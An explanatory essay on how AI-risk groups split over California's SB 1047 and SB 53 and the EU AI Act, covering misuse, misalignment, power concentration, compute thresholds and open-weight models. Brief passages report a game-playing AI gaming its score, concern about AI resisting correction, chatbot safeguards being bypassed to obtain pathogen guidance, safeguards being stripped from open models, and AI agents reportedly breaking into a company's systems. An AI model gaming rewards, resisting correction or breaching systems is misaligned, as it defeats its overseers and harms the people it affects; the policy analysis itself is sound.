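# Why groups concerned with AI risk have opposed each other over AI legislation

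## Which groups take part in these fights, and what does each want to prevent?

Since 2023, lawmakers in the European Union, California and Washington have argued over rules for the most capable AI models. Companies lobby over those rules, and so do non-profit groups that say they want to reduce the dangers of AI. These non-profits have repeatedly worked against each other on the same bill. They fear different harms, and a clause that guards against one harm can make another worse.

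In 2024, groups concerned with AI risk took opposing sides on SB 1047, a California bill written by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the largest models to assess whether those models could cause mass casualties or comparable disasters. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, co-sponsored the bill. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for trustworthy AI, argued that the bill would help a few large companies close off the technology and so make AI less safe. At the end of August, after the legislature had passed the bill, Mozilla asked Governor Gavin Newsom to consider the "serious harm" it might do to open-source AI and to "pursue alternatives". Because the bill needed only Newsom's signature, the request implied a veto, though Mozilla never used the word. Newsom vetoed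 the bill.

### Three different harms

**Misalignment** is an AI system pursuing aims that its developers and users did not intend. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) gave a harmless example in its analysis of SB 53, the narrower bill that Wiener wrote after the veto. Dario Amodei, now head of the AI company Anthropic, was developing a system that taught itself to play a boat-racing video game. The system learned to circle a harbour full of bonus items, ramming other boats and catching fire, because this scored more points than winning the race. People concerned about misalignment worry about the same kind of error in a system that runs something important or can resist correction. In September 2025 the committee's staff described the evidence for the danger of AI systems resisting correction as small but growing, and noted that experts disagreed considerably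 about it.

**Misuse** is people using an AI system to cause harm on purpose. The same analysis describes a classroom exercise at MIT in which students got around the safeguards of several chatbots and, within an hour, obtained the names of four potential pandemic pathogens and guidance on how someone might make them. The staff said only that chatbots could help an untrained person build a biological weapon "at least in theory".

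**Power concentration** means that a few people or organizations control AI and gain the wealth or political power it brings. For example, a company that rents out computing power and owns a stake in an AI developer can charge that developer less than it charges the developer's rivals. Economic Security California Action, a group that campaigns on economic power, made this complaint about Amazon, Google and Microsoft in a passage that the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted in its analysis of SB 1047. The political concern is that whoever controls the strongest AI systems could use them for propaganda or to suppress dissent.

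SB 1047 focused on misuse and misalignment, and did much less about power concentration. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) summarised the bill in June of that year, its list of "critical harms" covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage; a model acting on its own in ways that would be a serious or violent felony if a human did the same; and other harms of similar gravity. The parts of the bill relevant to power concentration were a ban on price discrimination by cloud companies and model developers, and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

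Bills of this kind apply only to very large **foundation models**, which are models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. (The final text of the EU's AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" instead.) Lawmakers identify the large ones with a **compute threshold**, the amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. This is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. SB 1047 and SB 53 both used 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly ten times what any existing model had needed as of June 2024. The EU set a comparable threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP.

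A threshold like this is easy to check but only loosely tied to danger. The 2024 committee staff admitted that a model trained with 10²⁵ operations might one day be capable of a critical harm, while models trained with 10²⁶ might all turn out to be harmless. So groups that dispute the number are usually also disputing who may change it later, and on what evidence.

### Three camps

The *catastrophic-risk advocates* mainly want to prevent mass harm from advanced AI, whether through misuse or loss of control. The Center for AI Safety is the best known in the California record. In May 2023 it published a one-sentence statement, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The Future of Life Institute had gone further two months earlier, with an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems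 more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. When Encode Justice, a youth-led group, wrote in support of SB 1047, it wanted something closer to ordinary product safety: tests before release, security against hackers, and monitoring afterwards, with a shutdown if necessary. All these groups want developers to have duties in place before a disaster, because they expect that waiting for proof would mean acting too late.

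The *open-source proponents* want AI models, code and weights to stay freely available for use, study and modification. Weights are the numerical parameters, learned in training, that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. An **open-weight model** has weights that anyone can download and run, whether or not its data and code are public. "Open source" usually has a stricter meaning, and the difference matters in law. SB 1047 defined an open-source model as one that people may freely obtain, modify and redistribute. In an August 8 letter to Wiener, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) objected that this definition excluded models released openly but with some legal or technical limits, as many developers' models are.

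EleutherAI is a non-profit research group that trains and publishes language models, and Hugging Face is a company that hosts models made by others. With Mozilla, they argued that openness helps safety because researchers, civil society and regulators can test an open model more easily than a closed one. They also doubted that a developer could give assurances about how other people would use its model, just as the maker of a word processor cannot assure anyone that it won't be used to write a ransom note. The comparison is weak on scale, since SB 1047 concerned mass casualties, which a ransom note does not cause. The open-source proponents and the catastrophic-risk advocates disagree about facts as well as priorities. In the post that accompanied the letter, Mozilla (2024) described the harms that the bill addressed as critical but "as of now theoretical", while also calling itself "highly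 aligned with the goals of mitigating risks from AI".

*Anti-monopoly groups* mainly want to stop a few companies from dominating markets or public life. Economic Security California Action, the clearest example, described AI as one of America's most concentrated markets and wanted fair, published prices for computing power and model access so that small firms could compete. TechEquity, which wants technology to benefit everyone equitably, fits this group only partly. In its AI principles, it demands that lawmakers address "concentrated power and information asymmetries", but it also makes demands about work, housing and healthcare.

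The boundaries between these groups are loose. EleutherAI publishes open models, but it also researches alignment and how models work inside, work that catastrophic-risk advocates want more of. Economic Security California Action co-sponsored SB 1047, a bill about catastrophes, with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice, and it joined Encode Justice again in sponsoring SB 53. The Future of Life Institute supported SB 1047 but warned that if CalCompute depended on private donations, the money would probably come from the large companies the bill regulated. It feared regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the companies it regulates. An anti-monopoly group could have raised the same concern, and Mozilla's argument against the bill was in good part about market power. Most of these groups worry about at least two of the three harms, but they disagree about which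 comes first when a bill forces a choice.

### Who counts as concerned with AI risk

People in these disputes disagree about which groups are "safety-aligned", so the term is a poor name for the groups described so far. SB 1047 was titled the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, but Mozilla said it would reduce safety. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Vote "No" on SB 1047* (2024), a coalition of business associations said it supported "safe and secure innovation" and asked legislators to reject the bill. Calling only one side "safety-aligned" would assume that its preferred policy makes AI safer, which is what the two sides were arguing about.

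A group counts as concerned with AI risk if reducing some serious harm from AI is one of its stated purposes, whichever harm that is and whether or not its favoured remedy would work. Mozilla and Economic Security California Action both meet this test. The California Chamber of Commerce does not, because it exists to represent businesses, and a sentence in a lobbying flyer does not count as a stated purpose. The test will include some groups with mixed motives, since it is easy to declare a purpose, but guessing at motives would be worse.

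Some groups are hard to classify. *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* describes the AI Alliance's work as "responsible open innovation" and lists safety and security among the coalition's goals. On that wording alone, the AI Alliance would count as one of the open-source proponents. But IBM and Meta launched it, with more than 50 founding members and collaborators that range from chip makers to universities and NASA, so it seems safer to treat it as an ally of the proponents. Hugging Face, as a company, also belongs with the allies.

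Anthropic and OpenAI are the hardest to classify because both say that safe AI is their mission, but SB 1047 would have regulated companies like them. In June 2024, current and former employees of frontier AI companies wrote in an open letter that such companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". Those incentives are a good reason to treat the companies as a separate group, though they do not show that any particular objection from the companies was wrong.

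The companies want different things, so they do not form a fourth camp. Anthropic told Wiener in an open letter in the summer of 2024 that it could not support SB 1047 without amendments, KQED reported, while Microsoft told KQED that it had no position. After Wiener made changes, Anthropic cautiously supported the bill while OpenAI opposed it, according to Axios in *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world*. Trade associations were more uniformly opposed, and some went further than the open-source proponents. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill made developers guard against "imagined threats". It also made the anti-monopoly argument that SB 1047 would entrench the largest developers. The committee's staff rejected the first claim, citing Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most prominent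 researchers, who both backed the bill.

Companies and trade associations still matter, because they can win amendments that non-profits cannot and because they raise the question of which government should act. Critics of SB 1047 such as OpenAI argued that the federal government should set the rules for AI. A federal law could override state laws on the same matter, which is called **preemption**. Wiener himself said he would support a strong federal law that preempted California's, Axios reported, but Congress had not passed one. States can likewise override the laws of their own cities and counties, and SB 53 included a clause that overrode local regulation of frontier models.

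### How a legislature records a position

Most evidence about groups' positions comes from the lists that committee staff print at the end of a bill analysis. California's lists use a five-step scale. In California, a "sponsor" is an outside group that helped develop the bill and campaigns for it. Journalists often use the word for the legislator who introduced the bill, whom California calls the author.

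| Position | What it means | Example on SB 1047, June 2024 | Treatment under a 2026 Senate committee rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | The group helped to develop the bill and campaigns for it | Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Support |
| Support | The group wants the bill to pass as it stands | Redwood Research | Support |
| Support if amended | The group would support the bill if the author changed certain parts | Electronic Frontier Foundation | Not listed |
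| Oppose unless amended | The group objects to certain parts and will drop its opposition if the author changes them | BSA, a software trade association | Opposition |
| Oppose | The group wants the bill to fail | TechNet, a technology trade association | Opposition |

The last column follows the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *Committee Policy on Letters of Support and Opposition* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and BSA both wanted changes to SB 1047, but under the 2026 rule the foundation would disappear from the list and BSA would become a plain opponent. The two middle positions can be close in substance. The California State PTA, a parents' and teachers' association that takes such positions on bills about children, describes "oppose unless amended" as a commitment to work with the bill's author and to change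 its position once the objectionable parts are gone.

Two other committees, Senate Human Services and Senate Elections & Constitutional Amendments, leave both conditional positions out of their analyses, the latter under its *Policy on Support and Opposition Letters*. A group that sends the same letter to different committees may therefore appear as an opponent in one analysis and be missing from another.

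A letter of concern is weaker than any of the five positions. Groups use it to point out problems and ask for changes without saying how legislators should vote. *Position Letters*, a 2020 notice from the California State Senate's housing committee, says that staff treat such letters as no position. But *Letter of Support or Opposition Rules*, from a California State Assembly committee, includes "concerns" among the formal positions.

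The August 8 letter from Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face was of this type. The three groups praised CalCompute, asked for a clearer definition of the "reasonable assurance" of safety that developers would have to provide, and offered to keep working on the bill. They also said that the bill needed significant changes to its "fundamental structure", a large request with three weeks left in the session. They were not opponents at that point, though calling them friendly critics would understate their objections. Mozilla's statement to the governor at the end of the month was closer to opposition.

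The lists also go out of date. When the Assembly committee analysed SB 53 in September 2025, its staff warned that some groups might not have had time to revise their positions, because the latest amendments had appeared only a week earlier. Under the Senate privacy committee's 2026 rule, a group that sends no new letter stays listed under its old position, even if the bill's author has since removed the clause it objected to.

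## How can one legal clause reduce one AI risk and increase another?

The positions on those lists often depend on one or two clauses. Many clauses in AI bills reduce misuse by keeping a model under its developer's control, so that the developer can see what users do with it and stop them if necessary. Anti-monopoly groups and open-source proponents worry about that same control. Whether such a clause is worth supporting therefore depends on how much misuse it would prevent, how much control it would leave with a few companies, and how harmful the misuse and the concentrated control would each be.

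### Duties that a developer cannot meet after release

Suppose a law requires developers to be able to shut down every copy of a model. Legislators write such a clause so that somebody can switch the model off if it helps attackers (misuse) or starts to act on its own (misalignment). A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can comply, but a developer that has published the weights cannot, because the copies are on other people's machines. The developer can take down its download page, but *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that users can pass existing copies to each other. The developer also can't see what people do with a model they run privately. The paper, whose 25 authors included staff of EleutherAI, Hugging Face and Meta, concluded that duties over later use are "intrinsically challenging, if not impossible,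 for open developers to meet".

Making developers liable for derivative models has the same effect. A **derivative model** is one that someone makes by modifying another model, for example by training it further. If a user retrains an open model to produce illegal material, this kind of clause makes the original developer liable. Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in the Stanford University policy brief *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, gave the example of a proposal by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley that suggested liability for developers. Closed developers can accept such rules more easily, and some had already promised to protect their customers against copyright claims. The brief made a similar point about watermarks, hidden signals that mark text as machine-made. The watermarking methods of 2023 did not survive further training, so an open developer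 could not guarantee them.

These duties formally treat open and closed developers alike, but an open developer can be sure of complying only by keeping the model's weights private. Fewer people can then misuse the model unobserved, but keeping the weights private can also add to power concentration, because fewer people can study the model, adapt it or build a business on it without permission from the company that made it.

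Open-source proponents usually present the impossibility of complying as a drafting mistake, but it may not be one. If nobody can stop a published model, a law that in effect forbids publishing it does what a catastrophic-risk advocate would want for a sufficiently dangerous model. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) stresses that a developer cannot undo a release or make users install a fix. A fairer complaint is that legislators who want to ban the open release of some models should do so explicitly and defend the ban. They could instead limit the duty to copies the developer still controls. Open release would then stay legal, but the clause would no longer cover the copies a malicious user is most likely to choose.

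### Fixed costs, thresholds and regulatory capture

Some duties, such as writing a safety plan or hiring an auditor, cost about the same whatever the developer's size. They reduce misuse and misalignment if they make developers look for dangers before release. But a hypothetical cost of $2 million a year would consume 20% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 million and only 0.02% of the revenue of one that earns $10 billion. The small company may give up and lose its customers to the large one. Bommasani and colleagues gave no cost figures, but they expected open developers, which publish their models' weights, to suffer most because these developers tended to have less money than the largest closed companies. Meta and Alibaba are exceptions, since they are large companies that have also published weights.

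The usual remedy is a compute threshold, which spares developers whose models are trained with less compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and gpt-oss-120b each took between 4 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. These open-weight models, released between August 2025 and January 2026, all fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and far below California's 10²⁶. Even the closed model GPT-5 falls below California's threshold on Epoch AI's estimate, which it labels speculative. Start-ups and university laboratories are therefore far from reaching the thresholds that trigger these laws' duties, and the claim that the laws burden small developers directly looks weak.

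A compute threshold high enough to spare small developers will also spare some models that are nearly as capable as the recent frontier. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one number, Kimi K2.5 scored 148 and GPT-5 scored 150. GPT-5 was less than six months older and, on the same estimates, had used more than ten times as much computation. For certain harms, compute is the wrong measure. Bommasani and colleagues noted that the image models used to make fake sexual pictures of real people needed vastly less computation than the large models that legislators proposed to license.

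The regulatory-capture argument also claims that large companies welcome or shape expensive rules because the rules hurt their rivals more. If this were the main motive, large companies should have lobbied for SB 1047, but mostly they did not. OpenAI and several trade associations opposed it, and Anthropic's support was cautious. A California Legislature analysis also lists the California Chamber of Commerce among the opponents of SB 813, a later bill on AI audits.

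This evidence is limited because companies can say one thing in public and another in private. They can also capture a law by weakening it, as well as by promoting it. Lists of supporters and opponents don't show who weakened a law, so finding that kind of capture would require tracing who asked for each amendment.

Concentration can also rise without anyone lobbying for it. A threshold exempts a small firm that builds on published weights, but the firm still loses its main input if the large company stops publishing them. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training the Llama 2 models cost around $6 million in computing time at February 2024 prices, an expense that users of the weights avoided. They also conceded that open models were unlikely to make a few companies less dominant in chips and cloud computing, and that the size of the economic benefits was "largely undocumented". This indirect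 argument is more convincing than the one about motive, but nobody in the dispute has produced a good estimate of the effect.

### Exemptions for open models

Some laws exempt developers of open models from duties that developers of closed models must meet. The EU's AI Act does so in part. Such an exemption should reduce power concentration, because it keeps capable models available to people who could not train their own. Users of an open model can also change what it will refuse to do, whereas the developer of a closed model decides this alone.

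The drawback is that an exempt developer need not test for dangerous capabilities before release, even though the developer is the easiest party for a regulator to find. After release, nobody can make all the users test the model. Bommasani and colleagues thought that regulators could often intervene at a later step towards harm. For example, a biological attacker still needs materials and laboratory skill, so companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their customers. This seems a good approach where an attack needs scarce physical supplies. It is less suited to cyberattacks, which need little beyond computers, although software makers and network operators can still defend their systems.

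A programme can also exempt open models by not covering them. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, a voluntary White House framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed frontier models reportedly does not yet cover open ones. The article also illustrates the case for openness by describing how Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that defences that stop one attack can later stop millions. A critic replied that a hospital, unlike a ransomware gang, cannot change its methods in a week. Both may be right, since Hugging Face has engineers who can deploy a new model during an attack and most hospitals don't.

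The definition of "open" also matters because developers can release weights, training data and code separately. Bommasani and colleagues warned that a hostile group could train its own model from published data and code, which a rule about weights alone would not cover. A broad exemption might also tempt a wealthy company to publish a model partly to escape the duties, which is not what supporters of small developers intend.

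### Legal protection for developers who pass an audit

A legislature can reward developers for passing an audit instead of requiring one. Under a clause called a safe harbour, the government approves private auditors, and a developer that passes their audit gets some protection if someone later sues it. The protection is worth money, so developers should volunteer for audits, and auditors should catch some dangers before release. Developers of open models might gain more than most because they can pass an audit before release, even though they cannot supervise later use. Public Knowledge (2024), a digital rights group, discussed such a safe harbour for open models in comments to the US government.

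The protection could make developers less careful. A developer that can be sued has a financial reason to fix any problem that could injure someone. The protection gives it less reason to do more than the auditor asks, and may leave an injured person without compensation. How much the incentive weakens depends on the wording. Pillsbury, a law firm, described the 2025 draft of SB 813 as giving certified developers an affirmative defence against claims for personal injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. Under that reading, a certified developer could escape liability even if it had been careless. BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, described the bill's protection as a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, which means the court would start by assuming that the developer had been careful, but the injured person could still prove otherwise and win.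 The presumption would weaken the incentive much less than the affirmative defence would.

Audits can also affect concentration. If audits are expensive, rich companies will buy the protection while small ones face lawsuits without it. If auditors compete for customers, the most lenient may get the most business, which would be another form of regulatory capture. Open models are a further problem because the auditor tests the version that the developer publishes, and somebody else may cause harm with a modified version that no auditor has seen.

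### How much harm do open models add?

Restrictions on open models and exemptions for them both depend on a guess about how much harm open release causes. Kapoor and colleagues proposed judging this by **marginal risk**, the harm open models make possible beyond what people can already do with closed models or older tools such as web search. A model that repeats facts about a pathogen that are already on Wikipedia adds little risk, even if the facts are alarming.

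Their method has six steps, and fake sexual images show how it works.

1. *Identify the threat.* People make such images of acquaintances and public figures.
2. *Estimate the risk without open models.* Photoshop had long made this possible, and users of one Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 images with older techniques.
3. *List the existing defences.* Online platforms can take the images down.
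4. *Look for evidence of added harm.* Users can adapt an open model to depict a particular person, run it on an ordinary laptop and get round its safeguards, and several real cases had occurred.
5. *Ask how easily society could defend itself.* Nobody can recall the models, though a crackdown on versions made for this purpose is feasible.
6. *State the assumptions.* Models that are already public will remain available even if later ones have better safeguards.

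The paper rated the marginal risk here as considerable. It rated the marginal risk from software that finds security flaws automatically as low, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new models too. It also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. None of those six showed an increase in risk on its own, though this did not make them wrong.

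Seger and colleagues argued for restricting the release of the most capable models. They accepted that openness had so far done more good than harm, and that the models of 2023 had arguably not reached the most dangerous level. But they worried about models "likely to emerge in the near future" that could help people build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. Publishing the code of ordinary software tends to help defenders, who find the flaws and repair them. Seger and colleagues expected this to work less well for AI models, because flaws take longer to study, repairs are harder, and a malicious user can decline the repair. They suggested releasing such models in stages, or giving researchers access through a system the developer controls.

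The two papers differ more over who should have to prove what than over the models of 2023. Kapoor and colleagues wanted evidence of added harm before governments imposed restrictions, while Seger and colleagues wanted a thorough risk assessment before developers took an irreversible step. Each position has a weakness. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their marginal-risk method does not weigh benefits against harms or allow for unknown dangers, and they left AI takeover scenarios out of it. The method can also miss gradual change, because if evaluators compare each new open model with the previous one, each increase in risk may look small while the total becomes large. Seger and colleagues wrote of "some" future models without specifying precisely which ones, so a harmless release does not count against their argument.

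Two bodies of newer evidence bear on both papers. The first concerns how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Evaluators usually measure this gap by finding the closed model with a similar score and counting the months between the two release dates. Epoch AI has done this for general ability, and its running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, adds a newer estimate for cyber skills. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also published results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, as has the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

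| Evaluator and date | Ability tested | Open-weight models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Leading models, on average | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Leading models since January 2026, on average | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
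| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The table does not show a clear trend. AISI had measured a cyber gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap narrowed on its tests. Epoch AI's general gap widened slightly, and its October cyber estimate is at the upper end of AISI's range. The true lag may also be longer. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate it by almost a factor of two. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, cautioned that CAISI and Epoch AI both test models in simple standard set-ups, without the coding tools that the models are trained to use. An estimate much more precise than "several months" would therefore be unsafe.

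Open models lag closed ones by several months, which supports arguments on both sides. On the marginal-risk view, an open model adds little ability, since a stronger closed model is already on sale. But people can use the open model without anyone watching. AISI described the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair their systems before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. It declined to predict whether open models would match the large jump in cyber skill that it saw in the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

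The low rating that Kapoor and colleagues gave to cyber risk in 2024 needs revisiting. It rested on a stated assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. In one AISI test, a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a closed model released less than seven months earlier. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users, for about $1,000 per browser release. These results make the 2024 assumption hard to maintain, though they do not show that criminals have gained much from open models in particular. They came from researchers' tests, and AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders.

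The other body of evidence shows that safeguards generally don't survive modification. They are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and those in recent open models did little to impede AISI's cyber tests. Researchers are trying to build sturdier safeguards. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of EleutherAI and AISI, claimed that a model resists tampering better if its developers filter dangerous material out of the training data. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes the result, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls built-in safeguards promising but at an early stage. Most developers of leading open-weight models don't report testing how well their safeguards withstand tampering, according to *Open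 Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

Seger and colleagues' argument about safeguards has held up better than their remedy. A law that stops a Californian developer from publishing its weights leaves the weights of Chinese companies such as Z.ai and DeepSeek available. If an attacker can download a comparable model from elsewhere, the law prevents less misuse than its supporters expect, while local users still lose access to the Californian model. Durable safeguards would make more difference than either a ban or an exemption, because an open developer could then meet a duty to publish only models whose safeguards hold.

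### Disagreements about values and about facts

Suppose that a hypothetical clause reduces misuse risk by 0.3 points and raises concentration risk by 0.2 points on a common scale of expected harm. Three groups each multiply the two changes by how much they care about each harm, then subtract the weighted increase in risk from the weighted reduction.

| Group | Weight on misuse | Weight on concentration | Expected cut in misuse risk | Calculation | Result |
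|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | (1 × 0.3) − (0.5 × 0.2) | +0.20 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 | (0.5 × 0.3) − (1.5 × 0.2) | −0.15 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | (1 × 0.05) − (0.5 × 0.2) | −0.05 |

A supports the clause, while B and C oppose it for different reasons, which a committee's list of supporters and opponents would not show. B agrees with all of A's forecasts but cares more about concentration and less about misuse. C shares A's values but thinks the clause would hardly reduce misuse, perhaps because attackers can get similar models from abroad.

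Evidence can settle only the dispute between A and C. If good studies showed that the clause would cut misuse risk by more than 0.1 points, C would gain from it and should support it. A and B disagree about how much a point of concentration matters compared with a point of misuse, which no study can determine. B would support the clause if it cut misuse risk by more than 0.6 points, twice what either group expects, but the two would still weigh the harms differently.

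In practice, groups don't publish how much weight they give each risk, and a group that fears concentrated power may also be quicker to doubt the evidence on misuse. In its objections to SB 1047, Mozilla both called the harms theoretical and complained about market power.

Legislators can sometimes amend a clause so that all three groups support it, without settling either dispute. Suppose an amendment exempts small developers, which reduces the rise in concentration risk from 0.2 to 0.05 points and leaves misuse risk unaffected. A then gains 0.275, B gains 0.075 and C gains 0.025. But such amendments usually weaken protection to some extent. If A and B also expected the exemption to shrink the clause's cut in misuse risk from 0.3 to 0.1 points, A would still gain 0.075, but B would lose 0.025 and oppose the clause again.

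## Who opposed whom over foundation models in the EU AI Act?

Negotiators on the EU's AI Act took more than two years to adopt both a threshold that spares smaller developers and a partial exemption for open models. The European Commission drafts EU laws. The Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then each adopt their own version. Negotiators from the three institutions settle the final text in closed talks called a **trilogue**.

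Most of the groups concerned with AI risk wanted binding rules for foundation models but disagreed about how far those rules should cover open models. The strongest opposition to binding rules came from companies and, late in the process, from three governments.

### The drafts of 2021 to 2023

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated uses of AI and had no separate rules for foundation models. It would have banned a few uses, imposed strict duties on "high-risk" ones and left most AI alone. A developer that only published a model would have had no duties unless somebody built the model into a high-risk system. *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, a joint paper by EleutherAI, Creative Commons, GitHub, Hugging Face, LAION and Open Future, praised the clarity of this approach.

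Catastrophic-risk advocates saw the omission of general-purpose AI from the law as a gap. The Future of Life Institute (2022) cited the argument of ALLAI, an organisation focused on responsible AI, that this omission risked stifling innovation. Industry usually argues the opposite, but if the law does not bind the developer of a general model, smaller companies that build products on it may have to answer for flaws they did not create and cannot fix.

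In late 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Council extended some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose AI systems, including open-source ones, and left the Commission to work out the hard questions later. The Council's text also exempted developers who ruled out all high-risk uses in their instructions and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. A large company could therefore have avoided these duties by adding a sentence to its terms of use.

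In March 2023 Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, the two members leading the drafting of Parliament's version of the Act, proposed a high-risk label for systems, such as ChatGPT, that write complex text without human oversight. Axel Voss, of the centre-right European People's Party, objected that the label would cover many activities that were not risky at all.

A policy brief from researchers at several institutes argued that general-purpose AI carries serious risks and that the law must not exempt it, as AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act* summarises. Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk* lists Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face among the brief's leaders, so at least some people close to open-source AI also wanted duties for original developers.

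Parliament adopted a narrower position in June 2023. A new Article 28b gave developers of foundation models specific duties without labelling the models high-risk. Developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, with independent experts involved. They would also have to check their training data, log their energy use, run a quality management system and keep documentation for ten years. Developers of generative models would have to disclose that the output was machine-generated and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. Parliament exempted most open-source components from the Act, but apparently not open foundation models.

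Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* attributes the retreat from the high-risk label to lobbying. The Observatory investigates corporate influence on EU law and belongs with the anti-monopoly groups. It found that members of Parliament reported 67 meetings on AI for March 2023, more than for any other month it examined that year. The timing fits the lobbying claim but doesn't prove it, since lobbyists would be busiest whenever legislators were drafting rules that affected them.

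### What the non-profits asked for

Brakel and Uuk (2023) set out the Future of Life Institute's requests in *AI Act Trilogue* in July 2023. They welcomed Article 28b but wanted it to cover every general-purpose AI system, including those released as open source. They thought a law written around ChatGPT might miss systems that plan ahead or take actions such as making dangerous chemicals. They wanted accredited outside auditors to certify these systems before release. They also wanted "know your customer" checks, in which the developer would ask each business customer what it intended to do with the system, check regularly that the answer was still true, and restrict or withdraw access if it found a danger.

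An open developer could not carry out those checks once people had downloaded its weights. Brakel and Uuk expected the checks to be easy for large developers, which would probably have to check only "a select number of customers". That describes a company selling access to a closed model. Their definition covered open-source systems, but they proposed no alternative that an open developer could carry out.

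RCG, another group concerned with catastrophic risks, focused on fewer models. Its *AI Act Trilogue* proposed especially strict duties for a category of "frontier models", initially defined by a compute threshold. The duties would apply whether or not the developer used an open-source licence. RCG argued that separating frontier models from the rest would relieve some of the concern about obligations.

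The six open-source groups also proposed tiers. In their joint paper, they accepted that every foundation model placed on the market or put into service should meet basic requirements on transparency, data governance, technical documentation and risk assessment. The remaining duties in Article 28b would apply only to models that were commercially deployed or exceeded a threshold, which a new EU AI Office would set and review.

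Their objections to the other duties were mostly practical. A quality management system presupposes a finished product and staff who know the law. Volunteers usually train models on other people's computers, so they cannot measure the energy use themselves. It was also unclear who would keep the documents for ten years, since EleutherAI had existed for nearly three years as an informal group of volunteers. The paper also argued that hiring outside auditors was expensive and often unnecessary when independent experts could inspect an open model.

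These are good reasons for adjusting the duties, but another of the paper's requests could have cancelled much of what it offered. The six groups wanted the law to state that publishing components in a public repository did not count as placing them on the market. If "components" included whole models, a developer that only uploaded its weights might have avoided even the basic requirements, however powerful the model was.

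Mozilla agreed with parts of both positions. In a letter to Parliament's negotiators, the Mozilla Foundation insisted on duties for original developers, a broad definition of the models covered, and the removal of the Council's exception for developers who ruled out high-risk uses. The Future of Life Institute wanted all three. But Mozilla also asked for proportionate duties for open-source developers, and warned that using "independent experts" could become a formality unless the law defined independence.

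Corporate Europe Observatory focused mainly on showing who had access to legislators. By its count, industry and trade associations held 185 of the 277 meetings on AI that members of Parliament reported in 2023, up to mid-October, and 84 of 97 meetings with senior Commission officials. It wanted foundation models to face requirements with outside checks. It also wanted legislators to keep large technology companies at a distance, as they had done with tobacco companies.

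### Companies that wanted few rules or none

The open-source groups wanted to adapt Article 28b, whereas several companies wanted to remove large parts of it. The Observatory obtained the companies' position papers from the Swedish government through freedom-of-information requests. In September 2023 Google wrote that the law should cover only the most capable foundation models, and only when someone deployed them for high-risk uses. Microsoft wanted to delete the references to independent experts. Google, Microsoft and Meta all opposed having to disclose copyrighted training material. Meta also sent governments a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of provisions.

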